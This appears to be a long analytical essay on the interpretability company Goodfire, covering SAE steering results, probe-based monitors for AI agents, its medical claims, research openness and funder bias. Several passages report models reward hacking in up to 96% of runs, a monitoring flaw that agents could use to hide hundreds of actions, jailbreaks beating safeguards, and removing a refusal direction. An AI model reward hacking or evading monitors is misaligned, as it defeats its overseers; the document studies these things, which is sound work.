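Another result casts doubt on the labels. In January 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues at the University of Bristol trained SAEs on language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. The resulting features still got interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models. An SAE can pick up regularities in the text itself, such as a particular word, that remain detectable after passing through a random network. A good score on a label test like Goodfire's therefore shows that the label fits the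 texts that activate a feature, but not that the model learned the concept or uses it.

A random network is an easy control to run. It works like a placebo in a drug trial, because anything a method finds in the random network can't be evidence of what training did. Potts and his colleagues have used such controls since their early papers, although he warns that his preferred methods can also find structure in randomness. A customer steering a chatbot would never think to ask for this test and would learn nothing about it from the product.

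Goodfire itself reported unreliable steering and duplicated features before either *AxBench* or the DeepMind results appeared. But outsiders made the more damaging discovery that simpler methods did better. In April 2025, about three weeks after DeepMind's announcement, Goodfire raised $50 million. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) describes Ember as the company's flagship and lists its development among the purposes of the money. Investors may have been backing the team more than SAEs, but the published criticism did not stop them from funding Ember's development.

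### The rebuttal of 2026

A bad result in *AxBench* could mean that a feature was useless, or that it had the wrong label. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), of the Technical University of Denmark, investigated the second possibility in *Steering LLMs?*. Earlier teams had mostly relied on language models to write labels. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used the tags that people had put on posts in Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums.

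They ran posts from 11 forums through Gemma 2 9B and recorded how often each SAE feature was active in each post. If a feature was active often enough in a post, they counted it as predicting a tag such as "baseball" for that post. They checked these predictions against the tags users had chosen. Suppose 40 posts have the baseball tag, and a feature picks out 36 of them along with four posts about other things. It is right in 36 of its 40 predictions and finds 36 of the 40 baseball posts, so it scores 0.9 on both measures. A feature had to do well on both to receive the label. The published score also corrects for some tags being much rarer than others.

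Jørgensen and Hansen removed rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, because a strength that has little effect with one feature may ruin the model's grammar with another. They say Wu and colleagues had used a single strength for all features.

With these changes, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a form of finetuning that needs relatively little compute, but it still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the comparison with prompting is slightly unfair, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. That matters if the aim is to learn how well SAEs represent concepts, but not to a customer who is paying for a change in behaviour and can get it more cheaply by prompting.

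The selection also limits the result, because these features had already passed several checks and provide little evidence about the thousands that failed. The new procedure needs labelled examples, whereas the main attraction of SAEs was that they could find concepts without any. Someone who already has a set of baseball posts can build a baseball probe directly, without an SAE.

Still, the study makes it likely that better labels would have improved a product like Ember. For most of the forums, the experiment takes less than a day on one machine with high-end GPUs, and the researchers developed it on a gaming graphics card. In 2024, Goodfire had the SAEs to try this on and a stronger financial reason than anyone to do it. It may have done so privately, but the published improvement came from two academics, three months after Goodfire announced it was retiring its SAE product.

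### From straight directions to curves

In February 2026, Goodfire put a short notice at the top of its old Llama 3 article saying that the SAE demonstration and programming interface were deprecated, meaning they were being phased out. By then, Goodfire staff had their own evidence against relying on SAEs. In an interview with Latent Space, they discussed cases in which SAE features did worse than probes trained on a model's raw activity, including at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal information. Businesses pay to detect these things, and Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, has put Goodfire's work into production.

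The best evidence that selling a product improved Goodfire's choice of methods is that its staff tried both tools on practical problems and were willing to say that the simpler one could work better. But Wu and colleagues had published the same conclusion about a year earlier, and the company might have learned it from them.

Goodfire still uses SAEs as one tool among several. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* lists them in Silico alongside probes, causal analysis and ways of tracing behaviour to training data. The company's research has moved towards what it calls concept manifolds, curved arrangements of related concepts in a model's activity. According to The Cognitive Revolution, most of its recent output is about this sort of geometry.

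The months of the year show why a curve might help. Imagine a model that uses two neurons to represent them and places the months around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Month number *m* sits at

(cos 30m°, sin 30m°)

so that December comes next to January. An SAE represents the activity as a sum of straight directions. It might produce one feature for winter, another for spring and so on, and nothing in the list would reveal that the months form a cycle. Steering would be awkward too. January and July lie on opposite sides of the circle, so pushing the activity in a straight line from one to the other takes it through the centre, which represents no month at all. Moving it around the edge would take it through February, March and the rest in order.

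If models store many concepts this way, that could explain why some SAE features steered Llama 3 so poorly. Goodfire originally suspected instead that a concept might be spread over several layers, while its SAE covered only one. Both explanations could be true. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* goes further and disputes superposition, the idea that motivated SAEs.

Customers probably had little influence on the idea of curves, but they have more on the size of the models Goodfire studies, because businesses want help with the models they use. Wu and colleagues, like Jørgensen and Hansen, studied models no larger than 9 billion parameters. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire had repeated its work on predicting the effects of training data, using models as large as Kimi K3, and he considers the field's reputation for studying toy models out of date. Working at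 that scale is useful, but steering along a curve still has to be shown to work better than simple methods such as prompting.

### Monitoring AI agents

Monitoring is a better test of the commercial argument because its results are easier to check. Developers want to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by a shortcut, such as finding the answer key instead of solving the problem. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for this behaviour. The company's researchers wrote simple examples of code with and without cheating and, as with the cat probe, subtracted the model's average activity on one group from its average on the other. They then looked for internet passages that strongly activated the resulting pattern. One was about manufacturers designing computers to be fast in speed tests but not in ordinary use.

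So Goodfire ended up using one of the simplest methods in *AxBench*, and one of the best at detection. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote *AxBench*, also co-wrote the Goodfire study. The company compared its probes with what a customer would otherwise use, a language model that reads an agent's written reasoning, and reports that the probes caught cases the language model missed. This comparison is much more useful to a buyer than anything in the Llama 3 article.

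Figures for a monitor on Kimi K3 followed in October 2026. The monitor reportedly caught 94% of bad sessions (a session is one run of an AI agent) and wrongly flagged 8.7% of safe ones. Checking 1,500 sessions cost $51, compared with $233 for the alternative, which was presumably to have a language model read every session in full.

How good these figures are depends on how common bad sessions are. Suppose that 1 session in 100 is bad and a company runs 10,000:

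| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 94 | 6 | 100 |
| Safe sessions | 861 | 9,039 | 9,900 |
| All sessions | 955 | 9,045 | 10,000 |

Only 94 of the 955 flags are correct, or about one in ten. The monitor seldom makes a mistake about a safe session, but there are 99 times as many safe sessions as bad ones, so the mistakes pile up. In general, if a fraction *p* of sessions is bad, and the monitor flags a fraction *s* of the bad ones and *f* of the safe ones, the share of flags that are correct is

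ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If half the sessions are bad, the same monitor is correct about 92% of the time. Bad sessions can be that common in testing. When Goodfire gave three open models, including Kimi K3, a set of standard agent tasks, it found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. But it counted a wide range of behaviour as reward hacking, such as reasoning about hidden tests or reciting a remembered solution. A business using an agent to process invoices might see a far lower rate.

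The monitor would save about $1,200 on 10,000 sessions, but reviewing its flags could cost more than that. If a person spent five minutes on each of the 955 flags, the work would take about 80 hours and cost about $4,000 at $50 an hour, with most of the money spent on false alarms. A company could instead have a language model check the flags first and have people read only those it confirms. Or it could raise the threshold, which would leave fewer flags to read but miss more bad sessions. For half the flags to be correct at the same catch rate, the monitor would have to flag fewer than 1% of safe sessions.

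A customer can work all this out from a few weeks of its own records. If there are too many false alarms, it will complain or cancel, and Goodfire will learn that its probes need fixing. Misses are harder to notice because nobody reads the sessions that the monitor passes. To find them, the customer has to inspect a random sample of those sessions, and the sample must be large when bad sessions are rare. In the example above, only 6 of the 9,045 unflagged sessions are bad, so someone who read 500 of them would probably find none.

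Startups were not the first to use such monitors. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of papers from January 2026, describes two-stage systems that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each developed. A probe that takes little compute checks everything, and a language model then checks whatever the probe flags. Anthropic's system uses activity from all the model's layers and checks the request and the answer together, while DeepMind's uses one middle layer and checks only the request. DeepMind also reported that known tricks for getting past safeguards still worked more than 1% of the time against every method it tested.

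Both developers sell access to chatbots and must check huge numbers of conversations, so they needed a method that worked and was cheap to run. Commercial pressure did help here, although the companies under pressure were selling the models themselves. Both systems look for users who want help with something dangerous, such as a weapon or a cyberattack. Goodfire has applied similar tools to agents that misbehave on their own, and can offer the tools to companies that run open models and have no interpretability team. *Don't Fight Backprop*, from The Cognitive Revolution, describes how Goodfire also uses probes to provide rewards during training.

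### DNA and Alzheimer's disease

The case for SAEs is stronger in biology. Researchers can't ask a DNA model in English what it has learned, so they can't use the method that beat SAEs on Gemma. They also can't build a probe for a biological pattern that no one has thought of. A method that lists unfamiliar features could be useful even if many of the features are meaningless.

The matches between Evo 2's features and known parts of genes are better evidence than a label written by Claude, because biologists had mapped those parts independently of the model.

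Patrick Hsu co-founded the Arc Institute, Goodfire's partner in that work. He made a larger claim in the announcement of Goodfire's second funding round, saying that the tools had helped his institute extract "novel biological concepts" that were speeding up its research. Hsu knows the biology and could judge well whether the tools were useful to his team. But he was a partner speaking in a press release, and a new concept needs its own evidence. A laboratory could alter the stretch of DNA that activates an unfamiliar feature and see whether the cell behaves differently. An easier first step would be to train an SAE on a copy of Evo 2 with random parameters. If the same feature appears there, it probably reflects some simple regularity in the letters of the DNA.

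The Alzheimer's result is more specific. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports that Goodfire identified a "novel class" of biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) in Prima Mente's model. As described earlier, the model relied mainly on the lengths of DNA fragments in the blood. This is a claim about both the model and the disease, and the two need separate tests.

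Goodfire could test on a computer whether the model depends on fragment lengths, by hiding them and checking whether its predictions get much worse. Testing whether fragment lengths indicate Alzheimer's is harder, because they also vary with how a clinic stores and processes blood. If most of the patients' samples came from one clinic and most of the healthy volunteers' from another, a model could learn to tell the clinics apart and appear to detect Alzheimer's. Researchers would need to test the signal on new patients from other clinics, with all samples handled the same way, and preferably without Goodfire or Prima Mente choosing the patients. Goodfire's claim that this is a major scientific finding, made in an announcement about its own funding, isn't that kind of confirmation.

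Knowing what the model relies on is useful even before such a trial. Prima Mente can now ask whether the lengths reflect the disease or how the blood was handled, which it could not have done with only a prediction. It also has a strong reason to find out, since doctors and regulators will want to see a diagnostic test work on people whose blood was not used to develop it. That is a stricter check than Ember's customers were likely to give an SAE, though it could take years.

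## How much of their research can outsiders check?

Outsiders can check a good deal of what Goodfire has published about openly released models, often more than they can check of Anthropic's work on Claude. They can check much less of Goodfire's work for customers or inside OpenAI. The model's owner seems to influence what becomes public more than the legal form of the organisation studying it does. Goodfire is the only startup in these comparisons.

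### What a check requires

Suppose a company announces that it has found a feature for deception in a language model, and that turning the feature down makes the model more honest. A readable account of the work lets other researchers look for gaps, such as a missing comparison with a prompt that asks for honesty. If they also have the model and the trained sparse autoencoder (SAE), they can feed in new texts and see whether the feature responds to novels and jokes as well as to lies. With the company's data, they can check whether the company tried enough kinds of text.

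Outsiders who have the training code can train the SAE again. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI did this kind of retraining in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), keeping the model and data the same and changing only the random starting values. For an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared again in another run. A deception feature might therefore pass every test on the released SAE but be missing from a retrained one.

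Peer review adds readers chosen by a journal or conference instead of by the authors. They mostly judge the written argument and seldom rerun the experiments. If a company tried 40 features and only one changed the model's honesty, the paper should also report the other 39.

Access to a model can also be temporary. In part of *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Cameron Berg, Diogo de Lucena and Judd Rosenblatt used Goodfire's Ember to steer deception features in Llama 3.3 70B and see how its claims to be conscious changed. Goodfire has since retired Ember's SAE service, but it had released the SAE, so other researchers can still attempt the experiment on their own machines.

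### Six publications compared

The six publications below are well-known examples rather than a random sample, so they illustrate the differences but are not a basis for ranking the organisations. Goodfire published three of them: its SAEs for Llama (2024 and 2025); *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), which applied SAEs to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek; and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which introduced SPD.

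Anthropic is the example of a frontier developer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), its researchers searched for SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they traced the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to reach an answer. EleutherAI is the nonprofit example, represented by Paulo and Belrose's study.

All six have a detailed public account, and none had passed formal peer review when it first appeared. Since these two parts are the same for all six, the table covers only the other five.

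| Publication | Code | Trained weights | Data | Model studied | Failures reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire: Llama SAEs | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goodfire: R1 SAEs | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Goodfire: SPD | Yes | Can be retrained | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Anthropic: *Scaling Monosemanticity* | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic: *On the Biology* | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
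| EleutherAI: repeated SAEs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For the Llama and R1 SAEs, Goodfire released examples of how to run them, but not everything needed to retrain them. It trained one of the R1 SAEs on a public set of math problems and the other on its own collection. The SPD paper covers models small enough for anyone to train from the published code. It reports failures openly, though mostly those of the earlier method that SPD replaced.

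Anthropic gets a "partly" because, two months after the study of Haiku, it helped release a tool that does similar tracing on open models. It also does well in the last column because it reports how often its methods fail, although outsiders have to trust it about the successes. Its researchers reported that about 65% of the features in their largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet never became active on the texts they sampled, and that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Haiku.

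Outsiders can check more of Goodfire's research than Anthropic's, largely because Goodfire studied models that other companies had already released. An SAE for Claude would be of little use to anyone who can't run Claude. Google DeepMind could release the more than 400 SAEs in Gemma Scope because Google had made the Gemma models public.

The table probably overstates how much of Goodfire's research outsiders can check. Goodfire's three publications all date from before its $150 million funding round and the launch of Silico, when the company had less to sell and more reason to make itself known. The table also can't include work that customers keep private.

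### Websites and forums instead of journals

Interpretability researchers were publishing on their own websites years before the startups arrived. The essays that popularised mechanistic interpretability, some co-written by Cammarata, began appearing in 2020 in *Distill*, an online journal that allowed interactive diagrams. *Distill* stopped taking papers in 2021, and Anthropic began a similar series on its own site. Other researchers posted on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related site for more technical work. Goodfire has continued this practice, and Cammarata's 2026 essay on neurons also went online without peer review.

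In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explain how the field came to have two publishing cultures. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the insides of language models for years and presenting their results at academic conferences. A newer group, many of whom were worried about AI risk, called its work "mechanistic" and discussed it mainly online. The word came to indicate a researcher's community as much as their methods. Because of this division, newcomers could miss earlier work on the same questions.

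Publishing online is fast, and long investigations don't have to fit into nine pages. Researchers can also publish negative results without persuading a reviewer that they are interesting. DeepMind's researchers announced in a blog post that SAEs had done worse than probes, and the post reached people who were about to spend another year on SAEs. Criticism can also be quick and useful. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) ends with comments from researchers elsewhere, some of whom had already replicated parts of it.

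A reviewer can make acceptance depend on adding a baseline, but an author who posts online can ignore a request for one. Forum commenters also tend to share the author's assumptions. If they all think sparse autoencoders are useful, they may not object to a post that omits the comparison with a simple probe.

Peer review is an unreliable filter. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 23% of them, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A forum post with code and weights can be easier to check than a conference paper without them.

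Researchers can post a finding quickly and still submit it for peer review. In April 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues posted on a forum their finding that a single direction in a model's activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. They presented the full paper at NeurIPS that December. Goodfire could do the same with its most important claims, and some months after posting them it would get the opinion of reviewers it had not chosen.

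### What health startups published

The blood-testing company Theranos is a warning about startups that bypass journals. It reached a valuation of about $9 billion with almost no peer-reviewed evidence for its technology, which turned out not to work as claimed. In *Stealth Research* (2019), Ioana Cristea, Eli Cahan and John Ioannidis examined how unusual this was. They searched PubMed, the main database of medical research, for papers from 18 private health companies worth at least $1 billion and 29 others that had reached that value before going public or being bought.

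The 18 private companies had published a total of 425 papers. Two companies, 23andMe and Adaptive Biotechnologies, accounted for nearly half. The others averaged roughly 14 each, and some had published none or almost none. Only 34 papers, or 8%, had at least 50 citations. Investors had evidently been willing to value a health company at a billion dollars without much published science.

Goodfire has passed the same threshold, but its PubMed count would be a poor measure of its work on language models. Anthropic's most influential interpretability research would also score close to zero. A medical paper can also pass peer review even if readers can't see its patient records, whereas anyone with enough computing power can run Goodfire's Llama SAEs.

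The comparison fits Goodfire's medical work much better. The company's claim about DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease is the kind Cristea and her colleagues had in mind, and doctors can't use a downloaded language model in place of missing patient data.

### Reasons to keep work private

A startup needs something its competitors can't copy. For Goodfire, that may be the software for training SAEs and recording large models' activations, more than any particular SAE. Releasing an SAE but keeping the training software private would make commercial sense, because other researchers could see what the company can do but would still need its tools or staff to do it on their own models. Outsiders can check the released SAE, but they have to write their own training software to find out whether a second SAE would contain the same features.

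Customers also have information they want kept secret. Suppose Goodfire finds that a bank's model uses postcodes as a substitute for race. The bank will want to correct the fault quietly, and its contract probably lets it, so other banks with the same fault learn nothing. Medical partners also have patients' privacy to protect, although that need not rule out all checking. Genetics researchers often let approved outsiders analyse sensitive records under supervision, and a company in Prima Mente's position could do the same.

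Some researchers keep work private because they think publishing it would be dangerous. Conjecture, the London company where Sharkey once worked, gave this reason in its 2022 policy on hazardous information. The company feared that research into how models work would help other people build more powerful ones. It classed its projects as secret (known only to named people), private (could be shared within a limited group) or public.

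There is some evidence for that fear. In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discussed a new language model design whose inventors had drawn on Anthropic's research into how models copy earlier patterns in a text. Hobbhahn and Chan still favoured publishing most work, with more caution about projects that seemed likely to improve models' capabilities. The paper by Arditi and colleagues raises a different danger, because they could make 13 open chat models comply with harmful requests by removing the refusal direction. But it also showed developers how fragile their safeguards were.

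An outsider can't easily tell whether a company is withholding a method because it is dangerous or because it is valuable. A policy written in advance helps a little, since the company can't invent the rule after seeing the result. Letting an independent reviewer read the withheld work would help more.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Researchers who find security flaws in ordinary software often allow the same kind of delay. The delay protects users if it has a limit and the assessor can check the fix.

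### The terms inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements of November 2026 provide less. OpenAI offers assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and saved versions of models, depending on the assessment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes common protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

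Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) called the details of Goodfire's part the vaguest of the four and asked what "deep access" meant. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, gives a fuller description in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. It says Goodfire will concentrate on "model forensics", which uses signals from inside a model during training to look for known risks and odd behaviour that ordinary monitoring may miss.

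The table sets out the main terms. "Unclear" means that accounts of the agreements did not settle the point.

| | Goodfire | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Monitor training and trace unwanted behaviour | Test whether models work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
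| Staff and time | Unclear | Six people, four months | Unclear | Six weeks, with staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Access | "Deep access" to models and systems, including signals from training | Selected models, training records, code, and employees whom OpenAI approves | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
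| Main audience | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI and the public | Unclear | OpenAI and the public |
| Publication | Some findings, as the work proceeds | Two reports | Unclear | One report, covering released models only |
| Redaction | Unclear | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material, but not because it is unfavourable | Unclear | OpenAI may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |

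Reinforcement learning, in METR's column, is training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success.

Apollo Research negotiated unusually detailed terms on what it can disclose about its work at OpenAI. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo may publicly explain the conditions of its work. It can publish important information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo can propose employees to interview, but OpenAI chooses them.

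Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. It has editorial control of its report and can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. Readers outside OpenAI therefore won't see all the evidence, but they should be able to tell roughly how much is missing.

METR's earlier work for OpenAI shows why such promises matter. METR (2026) disclosed in June that its post about the model GPT-5.6 Sol had needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, then examined OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions.

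OpenAI received a 61-page report on that work, while the public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes. Apollo and Transluce negotiated better terms than these.

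Critics still find the new access too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no common standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. thezvi noted that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

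He also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. That needn't make it less useful. If Goodfire spots a model learning to cheat during training, OpenAI's engineers can act that afternoon, which is much better than reading a public report six months later. But outsiders can't judge how often Goodfire was right unless it also publishes its false alarms and the problems it missed.

OpenAI bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, and the same ban would be a serious obstacle for Goodfire. A model still in training is nearly always internal, so Goodfire might have to wait for the finished model's release or leave out its most interesting cases. Even a published finding would be hard to replicate, because other teams would need the same saved version of the model. Goodfire could partly solve this by repeating the analysis on an open model and releasing the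 code, or by asking OpenAI to let another assessor rerun it.

### Does legal form predict openness?

In these examples, an organization's legal form is a poor guide to how much of its research outsiders can check. Goodfire and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, but Goodfire released the SAEs in the table and Anthropic didn't. Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary shareholder-owned company, released one of the largest public collections of SAEs. EleutherAI is as open as people might expect a nonprofit to be, but Transluce and METR, also nonprofits, have accepted limits on what they can publish in return for access to OpenAI's models.

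Two of Goodfire's projects from the autumn of 2026 make a better comparison because they involve the same company. In the first, which Ai2 described in September, Goodfire studied preference training, which teaches a model from examples of better and worse answers. Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to particular examples, then tested ways to fix it without losing the other improvements from training. Ai2 had already released the model, training data and code, so another team could remove the suspect examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappeared. Two months later, Goodfire agreed to look for unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's training runs, which outsiders can't check in this way without OpenAI's permission.

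Legal form may still affect how hard an organisation bargains. Transluce, which has no investors expecting a return, is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. A startup that hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to demand less. But Goodfire could adopt most of Transluce's other conditions without changing its legal form or giving away its software. It could publish the terms of its agreement, list the requests OpenAI refused, and say when a redaction has removed evidence for one of its claims.

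## Do investors and customers affect what is reported?

In medicine, company-funded studies report favourable results more often than other studies. There is no public evidence that an investor or customer has changed one of Goodfire's findings. But Goodfire has ties to two frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, and outsiders can see little of what it leaves unpublished. Too little is known about the investors and customers of other interpretability startups to say whether those startups are in the same position.

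### How money can bias honest research

A funder can influence research without anyone lying, for example by choosing which topics to fund. Coca-Cola has paid for many studies of how inactivity contributes to obesity. Inactivity does contribute, so the studies may be sound, but someone who reads enough of them may give less thought to sugar. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology companies do something similar when they fund research on how people use a product instead of how the company designed it.

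An interpretability startup has preferred research topics. If it sells monitoring, it will want to know what kinds of misbehaviour its probes catch, but it has much less reason to spend six months finding out whether a customer needs them.

A funder can also choose among researchers who already disagree, which Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner called "industrial selection" in a 2017 paper. One of their examples is a group of heart drugs from the 1970s and 1980s. Some researchers judged the drugs by whether they suppressed irregular heartbeats, while others wanted to know whether patients lived longer. Drug companies preferred to fund the first group, and the researchers they funded sincerely believed in their measure. When a large trial later counted deaths, patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo.

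Interpretability researchers also disagree about what to measure. Some check whether a feature's label fits the texts that activate it, and others check whether steering with the feature works better than a prompt. Suppose ten teams each publish one paper a year, and five of them always include the comparison with a prompt. An investor funds the other five, whose results look better, and each of those teams starts publishing four papers a year. The share of papers that include the comparison falls from a half to a fifth, even though no team has changed what it measures.

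Selective reporting comes later, when the results are in. If a company tests 40 useless features, and each has a 5% chance of looking useful by luck, the chance that at least one will look useful is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

The company can describe that feature accurately and still mislead readers if it leaves out the other 39.

In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues measured selective reporting in 74 antidepressant trials that drug companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. It considered the other 36 negative or doubtful. Of these, only three were published as such, 11 were published in a way that Turner's team judged made them look positive, and 22 were never published.

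Researchers can also apply a stricter test to bad news than to good news. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, researchers at its owner, Meta, accepted results with a p-value below 0.1. (A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if there is none.) Meta later worked with academics on a study of the 2020 US election that found that votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who stopped using the platform. The p-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 when the researchers corrected for having made many comparisons. They called the result not significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that it would have met the 0.1 threshold used in the study of benefits. The correction was good practice, but the study of benefits should have met the same standard.

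### What studies of other fields have found

Medicine has the best evidence on how much sponsorship matters. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the medical evidence network Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies found the product effective 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), so if 50 out of 100 independent studies found a product effective, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies' overall conclusions were also favourable 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51).

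Careless work doesn't seem to explain the gap. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard measures of quality, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Companies may have compared their drugs with a weak dose of a rival's, or left failures unpublished. They may also have mainly funded trials of treatments that already looked promising, which would produce a gap even if the studies themselves were unbiased.

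The evidence from social media research is about researchers' industry ties and the topics they study, not their results. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) took 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and searched public records for links between the papers' 1,210 authors and Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. They counted funding, jobs and joint work with company staff that fell within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover.

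| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers with at least one tie to a company | 49% |
| Papers in which a reader could find any tie | 20% |
| Papers with a tie, among the 227 that declared no competing interests | 42% |
| Authors with at least one tie | 21% |
| Papers whose editor had a tie, among those with an academic editor | 35% |

None of the editors' ties appeared in the published papers. A tenth of the authors received 79% of company support, measured in years of funding or collaboration, and authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had a tie. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but it could also arise because companies seek out researchers who are already prominent.

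Company ties also varied by topic. They were unusually common in papers about people sharing misinformation and rare in papers about how a platform's structure spreads content. The sample had nearly twice as many papers on misinformation sharing as on platform structure, although the misinformation papers averaged half as many citations. A company would probably prefer research on its users' mistakes to research on its own design. The study can't show whether company money changed researchers' interests or went to researchers whose interests already suited the company.

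The researchers defined a tie broadly. If one author of ten had worked with a Google employee three years earlier, the whole paper counted, even if it was about Facebook. But they probably also missed many ties. When they checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. They did not test whether papers with ties reached friendlier conclusions. Outsiders can't recheck the count, because the researchers kept the data private to avoid identifying individuals.

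Neither result gives a figure for interpretability. The increase of about a quarter in medicine comes from thousands of studies of products with a fairly clear test of success, whereas interpretability has far fewer studies and less agreement about what counts as success. The social media result is a better guide to disclosure. An interpretability paper usually lists its authors' employers, but readers may be unable to find out that the model's owner is a customer or that an author holds shares.

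### When the company sells the method

Goodfire sells the instruments it uses for its research, whereas Meta studies Facebook with surveys and experiments that it doesn't sell. If Goodfire's probes miss a certain kind of cheating, that is both a scientific finding and a reason not to buy them. Anyone who relies on the probes to find cheating would also find it hard to notice the flaw.

Drug companies have a similar conflict of interest because they pay for trials of their own products. But they need a regulator's approval to sell those products, and Turner could use the regulator's records to count the antidepressant trials that were never published. No agency keeps a list of interpretability experiments, so nobody can do the same count for Goodfire.

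But testing an interpretability method can be much cheaper than testing a drug. Wu and colleagues could compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with prompting without recruiting patients or getting Goodfire's permission. A startup that exaggerates what a method can do on open models risks a public correction from a university group within months.

Admitting that one method is weak also does Goodfire little commercial harm if it has another to sell. Its staff have said that probes sometimes did better than SAE features, and the company offers both. It would find it harder to admit that customers had no need to look inside the model. Its work on reward hacking did compare probes with a method that uses no internal activity. The result favoured the probes, so it is worth having another team repeat the comparison.

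In their survey of open problems in interpretability, Sharkey and colleagues credit companies' money and research with significant advances, but warn that companies publish more selectively than academics, often have financial conflicts of interest and may reveal little about their work. They cite Andreessen Horowitz as an example of how commercial interests can misuse the research. The venture capital firm, which opposed certain AI regulations, claimed in 2023 that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of models being black boxes. Sharkey and colleagues call this claim false.

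The survey doesn't estimate the size of either effect. Its authors included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, so the criticism came partly from inside the companies. The survey also describes a longstanding complaint that interpretability researchers leave out comparisons with simpler methods. Much of the work behind that complaint predates Goodfire, and academics did some of it. When a startup's paper lacks such a comparison, the cause may therefore be a habit of the field rather than pressure from investors.

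### Goodfire's ties to Anthropic and OpenAI

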